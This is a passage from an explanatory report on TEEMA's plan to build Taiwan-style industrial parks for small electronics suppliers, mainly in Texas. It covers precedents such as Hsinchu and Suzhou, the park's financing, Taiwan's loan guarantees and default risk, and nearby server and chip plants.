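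The pressure on small suppliers to move comes mostly from their customers. These suppliers have no chip quota to gain, and the general tariff is now half what it was before the deal. But if TSMC and the server makers buy more in the United States, a supplier that stays in Taiwan may lose orders to one that moves. American trade policy would then affect that supplier through its customers' plans as well as its own tariff bill.

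That policy may not last as long as a factory. A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken after the November midterm elections found that 62 percent of respondents supported efforts to repeal Trump's tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). Analysts at the bank ING, however, argued that the latest proposal showed American protectionism becoming harder to reverse, even as its legal justification kept changing. A supplier that borrows for ten years to build in Texas has to bet on whether the tariffs will last, or find a customer willing to sign a contract long enough to make the outcome irrelevant.

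## What kind of park is planned, and has the model worked before?

TEEMA plans a Taiwan-style science park, an industrial estate that offers serviced land, shared facilities and one office to handle tenants' dealings with government. Taiwan's chip industry developed in such a park, where the state owned the land and wrote the rules. Similar projects abroad have a mixed record, and TEEMA does not appear to have opened a park of its own.

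### Where the idea came from

The idea for the parks predates the American tariffs that made them urgent. In May 2024 J.W. Kuo, who was about to become economics minister, told TEEMA that the incoming government planned science parks in countries where Taiwanese companies had invested heavily, such as Japan, the United States and Mexico. Taipei Times reported that large companies would lead small ones abroad and the government would help them deal with foreign authorities. Kung's October 2026 offer divides the work in much the same way.

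In 2024, the worry was dependence on China. Richard Lee, then TEEMA's chairman, told Kuo that Taiwanese information and communication technology companies had produced $770 billion of goods in 2022, about 60 percent of it in China and only 12 percent outside China and Taiwan. Lee expected the total to pass $1 trillion in 2027, with 35 percent made in those other countries. On his figures, production there would rise from about $92 billion to $350 billion in five years.

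TEEMA had already signed a cooperation agreement with the Texas Association of Business under Lee, according to the Taiwanese reporter Fang. In March 2025 a Taiwanese trade official named the United States, Germany, the Philippines and Japan as priorities for helping companies abroad, partly through industrial parks with complete Taiwanese supply chains, according to Fastener World's *2025 全球經貿趨勢講座* (2025).

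The US tariff on Taiwanese goods rose to 20 percent in August 2025. That month Young Liu told TEEMA's board that the tariff could affect about a quarter of the association's 3,000 members, and the association proposed "TEEMA science parks" in the United States, Mexico and developing countries. Liu said he would use government channels and Foxconn's influence to get good terms, according to Tu and Hsiao in *US tariffs prompt TEEMA to plan science parks in US and Mexico*. (They date the meeting to March 18, probably a mistake for August 18, since Washington did not announce the 20 percent rate until July 31.) FreightWaves' *As US imposes tariffs, Foxconn counters with regional realignment* described the parks as Foxconn's own and said that the first would be in Texas.

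The confusion is understandable because Liu chairs both organizations. He became TEEMA's chairman on May 15, 2025 (Tu and Hsiao, *Foxconn’s Liu takes TEEMA helm, plots Taiwan’s global tech push*). The "Supervisory Committee" title in one October report was probably his old post, since a TEEMA vice president had listed him as "Convener of Supervisors" (Liao, 2023, *Introduction of Taiwan Electrical and Electronic Manufacturers' Association (TEEMA)*).

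### Mexico first, then Texas

By October 2025 Mexico had become the priority, according to Tu and Chan's *TEEMA promotes Taiwan-style science parks overseas, with Mexico as priority site*. A month later TEEMA said its first park would be in the state of Sonora, and named Poland, India and the United States as the other early locations. Sonora is next to Arizona, so a park near the border would be closer to TSMC's American fabs than any site in Texas.

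TEEMA also named its partners, Anue reported. CTCI, a Taiwanese engineering contractor, would plan the Sonora park and manage its construction. TECO, which makes motors and electrical equipment, would supply systems to monitor energy, water and carbon emissions. TEEMA would ask local governments for tax breaks and other favorable policies. It called the park an "advanced science park 2.0", modeled on Hsinchu Science Park in northern Taiwan, with shops and living space beside the factories.

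Six months later, Sonora was still only the leading candidate for an early launch, according to DIGITIMES's *TEEMA global science park plan takes shape with Mexico leading*. Tu (2026) reported in *TEEMA advances Mexico science park plan* that Sonora's officials offered help with visas and policy at an event TEEMA held in Taipei in July 2026 to attract investors. On October 21, five days after Kung's announcement about Texas, DIGITIMES (2026) still described Sonora and Poland as exploring partnerships.

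The Polish park, at least, has a named site. A TEEMA vice president announced in June 2026 that it would be in Miękinia, near Wrocław, with zones for battery manufacturing, smart devices and housing, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan Expo in Europe opens in Warsaw* (2026). The economics ministry promised to help TEEMA deal with Polish authorities, and it had opened a trade and investment office in Warsaw at the end of 2025. Taiwan News reported that the two sides also had a 2025 memorandum on special economic zones and industrial parks. Intel had planned a chip packaging plant in Miękinia but canceled it in 2025, so a supplier that had moved there early to serve Intel would have lost its customer.

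TEEMA surveyed the Indian market in spring 2026, and in July Liu said the Philippines might become the fifth location. He expected countries to want both AI data centers and their supply chains at home, according to CNA's *劉揚偉：菲律賓納TEEMA科學園區規劃 因應主權AI在地化* (2026). If he is right, demand for such parks could outlast any particular tariff. But more parks would also spread the same small suppliers over more countries, and a firm with 100 employees is unlikely to open five factories.

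Foxconn's plans seem to influence where TEEMA looks for park sites. When Liu reported good progress on the Polish park in June, he added that Foxconn expected to complete a contract to make electric vehicles in Poland by the end of the year, according to 中央社. Foxconn also makes AI servers in Texas. Letting the largest customer choose the location makes sense if suppliers need orders above all, but it may suit suppliers to Quanta or Pegatron less well.

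In June, Liu said plans for the American parks would be clear by year-end at the earliest and carried out within a year. This probably refers to agreements and the start of construction, since a working park would also need finished roads, utilities and factories. The Mexican project suggests that even this is optimistic, since TEEMA was still looking for partners a year after choosing Mexico. The American park has more political support, including a sentence in the January 2026 trade deal, so it could move faster.

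### What Liu's three aims would mean for a tenant

In July Liu gave three aims for the parks: roughly equal treatment for companies of every size, a single office to communicate with local government, and facilities that follow Taiwanese practice. The Central News Agency (中央社) reported them in one sentence, and TEEMA does not appear to have published rules for carrying them out, so their practical meaning has to be inferred from what a small company lacks when it arrives in Texas alone.

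Equal treatment would matter first in the price of land. Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer of 500 acres pays $150,000 an acre, while a company that wants five acres pays $250,000 an acre. If TEEMA bought the large plot and passed on its price, the small company would save $500,000. Small companies could also save on construction contracts and grid connections, where they have much less power to bargain than large customers do.

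TEEMA can set equal rents and charges inside its own park, but it cannot make a state or county give a $10 million investor the tax relief that it gives a $1 billion investor. Even with equal rents, a supplier to one of Foxconn's competitors might hesitate to tell a landlord led by Foxconn's chairman how much it is about to produce. Rules on confidentiality and on how the park allocates scarce space would reassure such a tenant more than a general promise of equal treatment.

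The single office would save tenants from learning a foreign system by trial and error. A company that cleans fab parts with acid may need a state air permit, permission to discharge wastewater, and approval from the local fire authority for the chemicals it stores. It may also need US visas for the engineers who install its equipment. Experienced staff could prepare these applications in the right order and reuse much of the work for the next tenant.

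Liu described the third aim as "Taiwanized" facilities, a term that could cover both factories and daily life. Taiwanese factories commonly run machines at 220 or 380 volts, while American industrial buildings usually have 480-volt supplies. A park with suitable transformers would let a tenant ship a production line from Taiwan and switch it on sooner, though the machines would still have to meet American electrical codes. With standard factory buildings sized for small Taiwanese firms, tenants also wouldn't have to commission their own.

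The plans for Sonora and Miękinia both include living space, so the Texas park may have apartments, Taiwanese food and perhaps Mandarin-language schooling. These would help a supplier persuade a production manager to move there with their family for three years. They would do less for the local workers who would have to fill most of the jobs. There could even be conflict if Taiwanese managers expected overtime or late-night calls that Texan employees would refuse.

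### How Hsinchu Science Park works

Taiwan's government opened Hsinchu Science Park in 1980, about an hour's drive southwest of Taipei. The government owns most of the land and leases it to companies that pass a review of their technology and business plans. A tenant can build a factory on a leased plot or rent space in a standard building. Leasing leaves a young company more money for machinery but no land to offer a bank as security.

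A government bureau runs the park and has powers that a private landlord lacks. It registers companies, issues building permits and carries out labor inspections, so a tenant can do much of its official business with one office. Tenants can import materials for export production duty-free. The park also has a school, with a bilingual section that the government created to help persuade engineers to return from the United States.

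Those engineers were essential to the park's growth. *The Silicon Valley–Hsinchu Connection* (Saxenian and Hsu, 2001) found that Taiwanese who had studied in the United States had started about 40 percent of the park's companies by the end of the 1990s. Many had worked in Silicon Valley and kept their contacts there.

Two universities and the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which the government founded in 1973, are next to the Hsinchu park. ITRI licensed chipmaking technology from the American company RCA in 1976, trained engineers to use it and built a pilot factory. It then spun off United Microelectronics in 1980 and TSMC in 1987. Some of the park's tenants therefore got their technology, their first employees and part of their capital from the state, in addition to a serviced plot.

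Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, reported in November 2025 that Taiwan intended to export this collaboration between industry and universities to the United States. The park TEEMA has described since then sounds more like an older Taiwanese model, the export processing zone that opened in Kaohsiung in 1966. The zone offered factories land, simple administration and relief from customs duty, and did not try to invent new technology. It may be the more useful precedent for suppliers that already know how to make products such as cold plates.

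### Did the park make its companies better?

Companies in the Hsinchu science park had revenue of NT$0.82 trillion (about $26 billion) in the first half of 2025, 11.47 percent more than a year earlier, according to Anue. Including the central and southern science parks, the total was NT$2.74 trillion. These figures don't show whether the Hsinchu park caused its companies' success. TSMC and its neighbors might have prospered elsewhere, and a park that admits promising companies will look successful even if it doesn't help them.

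*Are New Technology-Based Firms Located on Science Parks Really More Innovative?* (Yang, Motohashi and Chen, 2009) addressed this problem by comparing young technology companies in Hsinchu with similar companies elsewhere in Taiwan. When research spending rose by 1 percent, output rose significantly more for companies in the park, which suggests that they got more out of their research.

That is evidence of a real benefit, but the comparison doesn't fully separate the park's effect from its choice of tenants. It also concerns research, which is not the main business of a chassis or cable plant. A supplier in Texas would care more about how quickly it could start production, what each unit cost and whether it kept its customers, and Hsinchu's results offer little evidence on any of these.

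In 2025, revenue from integrated circuits in the three parks rose 34.33 percent, but revenue from computers and peripherals fell 28.58 percent because some large companies had moved part of their business to other regions. Revenue from communications equipment fell 19.84 percent after manufacturers shifted production to Southeast Asia. Chipmakers have been more likely to stay in Taiwan's parks than electronics assemblers, whose plants are cheaper to move. A Texas park that depended on server assembly would face the same risk of losing production if customers or tariffs changed.

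### What TEEMA could not copy in Texas

Many of Hsinchu's advantages come from public authority. The table compares them with what a private association could arrange in Texas.

| Feature | In Hsinchu | In Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Land | The state can expropriate it, and leases it to tenants | TEEMA or a partner has to buy or lease it from a willing owner |
| Permits | The park bureau issues many of them | City, state and federal agencies decide; TEEMA can only help tenants apply |
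| Water and power | State-owned companies supply both | TEEMA has to negotiate with local utilities |
| Import duties | The park gives relief on materials for export | Federal officials would have to approve a foreign-trade zone |
| Research | The state funds ITRI next door | TEEMA could sign contracts with universities |

Land is the clearest difference. Texas passed a law in 2005 that bars governments from taking private property for most economic development projects, so a county could not easily force reluctant owners to sell land for TEEMA's park. One farmer in the middle of the site could hold out for a high price. TEEMA would probably look for a single large tract instead. Texas has many of these, though perhaps not next to the factories that the park's tenants want to serve.

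Taiwan's government can also put the parks first when resources are short. During the 2021 drought, it stopped irrigation on more than 70,000 hectares of farmland to save water for homes and factories, and compensated the farmers. TEEMA could not ask for this in Texas, so it would need a firm water contract, on-site storage or tenants that use little water. Plants that assemble cables and racks need much less water than plants that clean parts.

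An American foreign-trade zone would replace only part of Hsinchu's customs relief. Companies in such a zone can delay duty on imported materials and avoid it on goods they export. But the park's tenants would sell mostly to customers in the United States, so they would usually still pay duty when their products left the zone.

Texas has the advantage of lighter land regulation. Most of its counties have no general zoning power outside city limits, so a factory there may need fewer local approvals than one in Taiwan, and TEEMA's office would have less work to do on them. Visas are harder because neither the state nor a county can issue them.

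### Subic Bay and Tan Thuan

Taiwan has tried before to move its manufacturers in groups. In the 1990s President Lee Teng-hui encouraged them to invest in Southeast Asia instead of China. One of the main projects was an industrial park in the Philippines at Subic Bay, a base the US Navy had left in 1992. Taiwanese investors developed the park with the Philippine agency that ran the former base, and Taiwan's government lent money for the first phase.

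The park's first tenant was Acer, then Taiwan's best-known computer brand, which opened a factory there in the mid-1990s. Other Taiwanese companies followed, but Subic did not become a major center for the industry. In 1999 the Philippines ended its aviation agreement with Taiwan in a dispute over passenger numbers, and direct flights stopped for months. This seriously disrupted factories that relied on visiting engineers and air freight, and the park's managers could not fix it.

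Competition from China did more lasting damage to the project. Taiwan allowed its companies to make notebook computers in China from 2001, and within about five years they had moved nearly all of their assembly there, mostly around Shanghai. Parts makers followed. China's lower costs and growing network of suppliers outweighed official encouragement and a ready site at Subic. Texas is in a better position because several server makers have already chosen it, but the park would still depend on their staying.

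Tan Thuan, in Ho Chi Minh City, did much better. It opened in 1991 as Vietnam's first export processing zone, on about 300 hectares of marshy land beside the Saigon River. The Taiwanese developer, Central Trading & Development, had ties to the Kuomintang, then Taiwan's ruling party. The developer held 70 percent of the joint venture, and a city-owned company held the rest.

The developer had to provide much of what a state would normally supply. It drained the land, built roads and built a power station because the city was short of electricity. The zone took years to fill but eventually attracted about 200 companies and more than 60,000 workers. Many of the tenants were Japanese, so a Taiwanese developer does not have to depend on Taiwanese tenants, which is encouraging for Kung's offer to admit American firms.

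The comparison with Texas is limited because Tan Thuan offered cheap labor for making exports, while a Texas park would offer expensive labor close to the customer. Tenants in Texas would still save money by sharing facilities, as they did at Tan Thuan, where few could have built a power station alone.

### Singapore's experience in Suzhou

Singapore made the best-known attempt to export a whole system of park administration. In 1994, it began building an industrial park with China in Suzhou, near Shanghai. A Singapore-led consortium held 65 percent of the development company, and Singaporean officials trained their Chinese counterparts in planning and in dealing with investors. Both national governments supported the project, but TEEMA can't count on the same support in Texas.

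However, Suzhou's city government already had its own industrial park across town. It owned a much larger share of that park and promoted it to the same foreign companies at lower prices. The joint park lost money for years. In 2001 Singapore cut its share to 35 percent and handed control to the Chinese side, which then had a strong reason to fill the joint park. The park soon became profitable and is now one of China's most successful.

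Ownership probably explains part of the difference from Tan Thuan, where the city had a stake from the beginning. TEEMA could offer a Texas city or county a share in its park, but a local government might want the tenants without the risk. Even without a share, it would have some interest in a full park, because property taxes fund much of local government in Texas. The same taxes would give neighboring counties a reason to offer TEEMA's tenants cheaper land.

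## Who would pay for the park, and who would bear the losses?

Private investors would pay for the park under the plan, and they would be the first to lose money if it failed. Taiwan's government would share some of the risk through guarantees that cover up to half of a loan. TEEMA has yet to name an investor, so nobody outside the project can say how the cost would be divided. But the main rules of the guarantee program are public, so we can estimate how much each party would lose if a borrower defaulted.

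### What $2 billion to $4 billion might buy

The developer of a park buys land, builds roads, brings in power and water, and may put up buildings to rent out. Each tenant pays for its own machines, and for wages and materials until customers start paying. The ministry has not said whether its estimate of $2 billion to $4 billion includes any of the tenants' spending.

A rough estimate suggests that the $4 billion includes buildings. Suppose a park for 200 small suppliers covers 1,500 acres at $150,000 an acre. The land would cost $225 million. If each supplier gets a 100,000-square-foot building at $120 a square foot, the buildings would cost another $2.4 billion. The total of about $2.6 billion would leave up to $1.4 billion for roads, substations, water treatment and housing. Without buildings, TEEMA would struggle to spend even $2 billion, unless the park were much larger or had its own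 power station.

The tenants' equipment would probably cost extra, on top of the $4 billion for the park. If each of the 200 tenants spent $20 million on equipment, that would add another $4 billion, which they would have to raise themselves.

### Who could own the park?

TEEMA is a membership association, so it would probably set up or join a separate company to own the park. The company could borrow against the land, and its shareholders could lose only what they invested, unless they also guaranteed its debts. Neither TEEMA nor the ministry has disclosed the legal form, the shareholders or the planned mix of shares and loans.

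Foxconn and its competitors are obvious candidates to invest, since they have the money and would gain from having suppliers nearby. Taiwanese life insurers might invest for the steady rent. An American developer could contribute land it already owns in return for a share, which could give TEEMA a site before it raised any money. Tenants could also buy their plots. The developer would get cash back early, but a small company would have less to spend on machines and would bear the loss if land prices fell.

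Suppose the company builds a $4 billion park with $1.6 billion from shareholders and $2.4 billion in loans. If too few tenants come and the park sells for only $2 billion, the shareholders lose their whole investment and the lenders lose $400 million. Lenders therefore often want signed leases before they finance construction. Since TEEMA has not announced any tenants, a large company might have to promise to cover the rent on empty space. Foxconn could make that promise without paying to build the park, but it would then take on much of the risk that suppliers stay away.

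### How much rent would investors need?

The income a park needs depends on its cost, the return that investors want and how long they will wait for their money. With equal yearly payments, the formula is:

**yearly payment = cost × rate ÷ (1 − (1 + rate)^−years)**

Recovering the park's $4 billion cost over 25 years at 7 percent would take about $343 million a year, or about $1.7 million from each of 200 tenants. The rate, period and number of tenants are illustrative. The table changes one input at a time.

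| Case | Needed each year | Per tenant |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion, 7 percent, 200 tenants | $343 million | $1.72 million |
| Cost falls to $2 billion | $172 million | $0.86 million |
| Return falls to 5 percent | $284 million | $1.42 million |
| Only 100 tenants come | $343 million | $3.43 million |

These amounts leave out maintenance, insurance, property tax and the years it takes to fill the park.

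A half-empty park could not double its rent, because its tenants would leave. If 100 tenants each paid the original $1.72 million, investors would collect $172 million a year and earn about 0.5 percent on their $4 billion instead of 7 percent. Their return therefore depends more on how quickly the park fills than on a modest change in interest rates.

For a tenant that sells $50 million of parts a year from its Texas plant, $1.7 million in rent is 3.4 percent of sales. If it also borrows $20 million for machines at 7 percent over ten years, it pays another $2.8 million a year. Rent and loan payments together take about 9 percent of sales, before wages and materials. A supplier with thin margins might not be able to afford that, even if a guarantee helps it get the loan.

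### How Taiwan's loan guarantees work

The National Development Council, the government's economic planning agency, designed the guarantee program. The National Development Fund, a government investment fund, put up $800 million in capital, and 15 Taiwanese banks pledged $575 million, for a total of $1.375 billion. The state-owned Export-Import Bank also signed the contracts that launched the program on July 31, 2026.

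That capital can support up to $55 billion of loans, according to CNA's *投資美國融資保證受理申請 首期帶動550億美元融資* (2026). Taipei Times (2026) reported that the program can guarantee up to 20 times its capital and cover up to 50 percent of a loan. Twenty times $1.375 billion is $27.5 billion of guarantees, which would support $55 billion of loans if each guarantee covered half of a loan.

The council plans five phases with a total of about $6.25 billion of capital. By the same arithmetic, that would support $125 billion of guarantees on $250 billion of loans. Taiwan reaches the $250 billion in the January 2026 trade deal only by counting each full loan, including the half it does not guarantee. The US Department of Commerce's fact sheet refers to guarantees, not loans, so the two governments could disagree about whether the program fulfills the pledge.

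Taiwanese companies and foreign companies under Taiwanese control can apply to the program, according to a statement by Bank SinoPac, one of the 15 lenders, in CNA's *永豐銀行出資2,500萬美元 參與國發會「企業投資美國融資保證機制」* (2026). The program covers the chip, information and communications supply chains, and other projects that the authorities approve. Borrowers can spend the money on machinery, day-to-day operations or developing industrial clusters.

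The mention of clusters could make the park's owner eligible for a guarantee, as well as its tenants. In the example above, if the program guaranteed half of the park's $2.4 billion in loans, it would bear $200 million of the lenders' $400 million loss. However, Kung has offered guarantees only to suppliers, not to the park's owner. An American-owned tenant would probably not qualify.

The program sets the fee and the size of the guarantee case by case, E.SUN Bank said in CNA's *玉山銀行參與「企業投資美國融資保證機制」2,500萬美元 助攻台商赴美佈局* (2026). One company can borrow up to $5 billion, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. Yeh Chun-hsien, the minister who heads the council, said a cap would stop large borrowers from crowding out others. But if each borrowed $5 billion, 11 companies could use up the first phase.

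Lin Chi-chao, chief economist at Cathay United Bank, said in Focus Taiwan's *US$250 billion gov't credit guarantee to help firms raise funds* (2026) that TSMC, the largest company, might not need a guarantee, but smaller companies might. Loans of $20 million each to 200 park tenants would use only 7 percent of the guarantee program's first phase.

Taiwanese companies are keen to use government-backed credit to expand abroad. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan firms accelerate overseas expansion as subsidy loan quotas run dry*, reported that they had nearly exhausted a separate NT$30 billion ($935 million) round of Ministry of Finance loans and had registered for all of the next round, worth NT$60 billion. Those loans are for overseas investment in general, so they are only indirect evidence of interest in Texas.

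As of early December 2026, neither the council nor the banks appear to have reported issuing a guarantee under the new program, so it is too early to tell whether small suppliers can get one or what they would pay for it.

### What happens if a tenant defaults?

Suppose a tenant borrows $20 million and fails before repaying any of it. The bank sells the machines and other collateral for $8 million, leaving a loss of $12 million. If a guarantor covered 80 percent of the loan and shared the recovered money with the bank in proportion, the guarantor would lose $9.6 million and the bank $2.4 million. Taiwan's program covers at most 50 percent, and at that limit each would lose $6 million.

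| Share of the loan guaranteed | Guarantor's loss | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $12 million |
| 50 percent, the program's maximum | $6 million | $6 million |
| 80 percent, hypothetical | $9.6 million | $2.4 million |

The rule for sharing recovered money can matter as much as the percentage guaranteed. If the bank could put all of the $8 million recovered toward its own half of the loan, it would lose only $2 million, and the guarantor would lose $10 million. The council does not appear to have published its rule.

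A bank that stands to lose $6 million has good reason to check whether the borrower has real orders, but it also has reason to refuse a small company whose main asset would be a new factory in Texas. The US Small Business Administration, which backs bank loans to small American firms, usually guarantees 75 percent of larger loans. Taiwan guarantees a lower share, which protects public money but makes loans harder to get for some of the suppliers the park is meant to attract.

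The bank may also ask the supplier's parent company in Taiwan to promise repayment. If it does, the family that owns the business could lose its factory at home if the Texas plant fails. A separate loan guarantee would not necessarily prevent this, because the guarantor would also want its money back.

Several tenants could easily fail at the same time. If Foxconn or another large customer moved its orders elsewhere, many suppliers would lose sales in the same year, and the park would lose their rent. With so many used machines for sale locally, the bank might recover 20 percent of each $20 million loan instead of 40 percent, and lose $16 million instead of $12 million.

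### How much could Taiwan's public lose?

The National Development Fund's $800 million is the most visible public money at risk. Taipei Fubon Bank, which is contributing $25 million, said in a company filing republished by Washinmura (2026) that it would share liability for compensation with the fund. If all contributors share losses in proportion to their contributions, the fund would bear about $3.5 million of the guarantor's $6 million loss in the example, and the banks would bear the other $2.5 million.

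The program's capital equals 5 percent of the guarantees it can support. If the program lent the full $55 billion, guaranteed half of every loan and recovered 40 percent after each default, it would run out of capital once borrowers had defaulted on about 8 percent of the lending. Under the same assumptions, a single default on a $5 billion loan would cost it $1.5 billion, more than its first-phase capital, though companies able to borrow that much seldom fail. The council does not appear to have explained who would pay for losses that exceed the capital.

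Public exposure also extends beyond the fund, because eight of the 15 banks are state-owned, according to a CNA report republished by Washinmura. One of them, Bank of Taiwan, is contributing $75 million and could lend up to $7.172 billion, according to CNA's *響應企業投資美國融資保證機制 臺銀出資7,500萬美元* (2026). If it lent the full amount with the maximum guarantee on every loan, it would still carry almost $3.6 billion of the risk. Its actual losses should be lower, because most of the loans should be repaid.

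Critics in Taiwan have focused on the scale of the investment and seem to have paid little attention to the possible cost of defaults. The guarantees are open to the objection that a supplier's owners would keep the profits from a factory in Texas while Taiwan's public shared the losses. Fees could compensate the public for that risk, but outsiders cannot judge whether they are high enough until the council publishes them. The program also began taking applications before Taiwan's legislature voted on the trade deal that promised it.

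The government has not had to answer that objection directly, but officials have described several limits on the risk. The council says the program shares lending risk with the banks, according to *Taiwan fund launches US$800M guarantee plan for US investment* (Chuang, 2026). Yeh has said the government's share of the capital, now 58 percent, should gradually fall to half. In January, Premier Cho Jung-tai presented the guarantees alongside a proposed NT$93 billion ($2.9 billion) to support domestic industry, Taiwan Today reported. That spending might ease worries about neglecting companies at home, but it would not reduce losses in Texas.

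### Help from the Dallas office

The Ministry of Economic Affairs also offers help that involves little financial risk. In 2025 it opened an office in Dallas to help Taiwanese companies expand, its third such base after Prague and Fukuoka, according to Taiwan News. Staff there could introduce suppliers to landowners, utilities and state officials before they spend money on consultants. The office could also provide the visa help that Kung has promised.

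Neither the ministry nor TEEMA has explained how the Dallas office would divide the work with the one TEEMA plans for the park. The ministry would probably be more useful with federal and state officials, who have reason to talk to a foreign government. TEEMA's staff would be better placed to handle a tenant's building permit or electricity connection.

Taiwanese banks are also moving closer to their borrowers. In May 2026, Taiwan's financial regulator allowed E.SUN to turn its Dallas office into a full branch. A loan officer based there could visit a supplier's plant and talk to its customers before the bank lent its own money.

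## Which factories in Texas would the park serve?

The park's first customers would be the companies that assemble AI servers in Texas. Four Taiwanese server makers have plants running there, and a fifth is about to start. TSMC, the other customer Kung has in mind, makes no chips in the state. It has applied for a Texas tax break on a $22.6 billion plant that would begin operating in 2031, but has not decided whether to build it.

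### Server plants in four parts of the state

The table shows the five companies' plants. Most of the details come from 林. GB200 and GB300 are Nvidia systems that combine its AI chips with a central processor.

| Company | Place | Product | Size and stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | Houston | Complete racks and clusters | Six plants, still expanding |
| Wistron | Fort Worth | GB300 systems | $700 million plant of 324,000 square feet, open since July 2026; a larger one due in 2027 |
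| Wiwynn | Socorro, near El Paso | Servers for cloud companies | First building open since September 2026; second due to start production in spring 2027 |
| Pegatron | Williamson County, near Austin | GB200 and GB300 systems | Already shipping |
| Compal | Williamson County, near Austin | Servers | Trial production planned for late 2026, volume production for early 2027 |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the opening of Wistron's plant, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan 'epicenter' of advanced electronics manufacturing* (2026). It was the first American plant to make GB300 systems in volume. Nvidia has promised to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States, which should give these plants plenty of work, though the promise includes no minimum.

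Small suppliers nearby probably have the most to gain from Foxconn's Houston plants. These plants mainly install servers in racks and join the racks into clusters, and at those stages a leaking coolant pipe or a badly fitting chassis can delay a very expensive product. Wistron probably has less need for nearby suppliers, because its systems contain more of the small, valuable parts that are cheap to fly in from Asia.

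The expansion plans are large but conditional. Wiwynn, a Wistron affiliate, eventually wants more than 1.7 million square feet in Socorro, about five times the size of Wistron's first plant. Wistron may add a third plant in Fort Worth if it gets enough orders. A supplier that built a factory large enough to serve all of these plants would take a bigger risk than Wiwynn or Wistron, which can stop expanding after any one of them.

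### Why do two counts of the investment differ by $4 billion?

TrendForce puts the Texas commitments of the five companies in the table at more than $7 billion. *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion* (Wang, 2026) gives a much smaller total for eight Taiwanese electronics manufacturers. The longer list should have the larger total, so the two figures must measure different things.

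Wang adds up the factory-related asset transactions and investment plans that companies have disclosed since January 2024. Texas accounts for nearly half of the eight companies' American total, so that total must be about $6 billion. TrendForce's figure for five companies in Texas alone is higher. It probably includes more spending on machinery and later phases, and perhaps some spending from before 2024.

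Suppose a company buys a building for $100 million and says it will eventually spend another $600 million on machines and a second plant. A count of factory site deals might record $100 million, while a count of commitments would record $700 million. The smaller figure better reflects the money companies have already tied to a particular place, while the larger is closer to what they might spend if demand holds up.

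Wang's list also includes at least three companies that are not in TrendForce's count. If any of them make parts, then some suppliers have already come to Texas without a park.

Neither total measures how much the plants will buy. A single AI rack can cost several million dollars, so even a modest assembly plant may handle parts worth billions of dollars a year. Most of that value is in chips and memory, which the park's tenants would not make.

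### Samsung, Texas Instruments and other chipmakers

Texas already has a large chip industry that developed mostly without TSMC. A brochure from the Texas Governor's Office (2025) reports more than 51,500 workers and at least 13 existing or announced plants that make chips or their components. It also reports that Texas exported $19.6 billion of semiconductors and other electronic components in 2024, compared with Arizona's $3.4 billion. However, that category includes more than chips, and the 2024 figures are too early to include much of TSMC's output in Phoenix.

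Texas Instruments makes chips that manage power and process signals. It could build as many as four fabs in Sherman, north of Dallas, for up to $40 billion. GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese company that makes the silicon wafers on which fabs build chips, opened a plant in Sherman in 2025. It supplies TSMC but is much too large to need TEEMA's help.

Samsung has made chips in Austin since the 1990s and is now equipping a more advanced fab in nearby Taylor. The company aims to begin trial production there by the end of 2026 and full production in 2027, according to *德州成晶片新重鎮 台積電馬斯克比鄰* (黃, 2026). Tesla has signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips from the plant.

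These fabs have attracted suppliers. South Korea's Dongjin Semichem and the Japanese-owned MGC Pure Chemicals have announced expansions in Killeen, north of Austin. KoMiCo, another South Korean company, cleans and coats parts from chipmaking machines. These suppliers came to Texas without a national industrial park, and a Taiwanese chemical or cleaning firm would have to compete with them. But it could also sell to Samsung or Texas Instruments while it waited for TSMC.

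Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX plan to build a chip plant called Terafab in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, but this project is much less certain. The first phase would cost about $16.8 billion and employ at least 3,000 people, and later phases could bring the total cost to $119 billion. The plant would make AI chips for Tesla's robots and self-driving cars, and processors for SpaceX's planned data centers in space.

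The Texas Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, recommended a tax agreement for Terafab. The project's agreements were active by August 2026, but the plant was still only a proposal (Graves, 2026, *SpaceX Terafab representatives answer questions at Grimes County Commissioners Court*). TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, confirmed in October that TSMC was discussing Terafab with customers and insisted that it would have to manage any fab work it took on (自由時報, 2026, *台積電德州新廠傳砸3.8兆*). Such a role could bring TSMC's usual suppliers to Grimes County, but TSMC has not announced a deal.

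### TSMC's American fabs are in Arizona

TSMC's only advanced American fab in operation is in Phoenix, though it also has an older, smaller one in Camas, Washington. Its second Phoenix fab should start volume production in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC began building the fifth on December 4, 2026, but has not said when that fab will make its first chips. Its plans for Arizona now include 10 fabs, two packaging plants and a research center, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026).

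Wei said at the December groundbreaking that TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion. President Trump, who was there, said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then explained that Wei meant the $100 billion it had announced in July, and that its Arizona investment "remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House official stood by the $365 billion figure.

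TSMC's figure is almost certainly right, since the company is committing its own money and the amounts described by the US Department of Commerce add up to $265 billion. They are an original commitment of $65 billion, another $100 billion in March 2025 and a further $100 billion in July 2026. The White House seems to have counted the last $100 billion twice.

Arizona is therefore the obvious place for a firm that sells acid or cleans fab parts, because TSMC runs a fab there and is building more beside it. A Texas site would make sense for such a firm only if it could win orders from other chipmakers or if TSMC also decided to build in Texas.

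### What has TSMC asked Texas for?

In October, Wei confirmed that TSMC had sent a team to assess Texas. Bloomberg had earlier reported that the company was considering six fabs near Dallas, at about $20 billion each, but TSMC did not confirm the report. The application that became public in November instead lists a site near College Station in Brazos County, about 180 miles south of Dallas.

TSMC's Arizona subsidiary filed the application. The application is for one or more fabs that would make chips on 2-nanometer or more advanced processes, among the most advanced in the industry. The project would cost about $22.6 billion. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) attributes $14 billion of that to tools and equipment. TSMC has budgeted most of the equipment spending for 2030. Construction would start in 2027 and operation in 2031.

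黃 gives more of the filing's estimates:

- The site covers about 3,232 acres, 1.6 times the area of TSMC's Phoenix campus.
- Construction would need about 18,000 workers at its peak in 2029.
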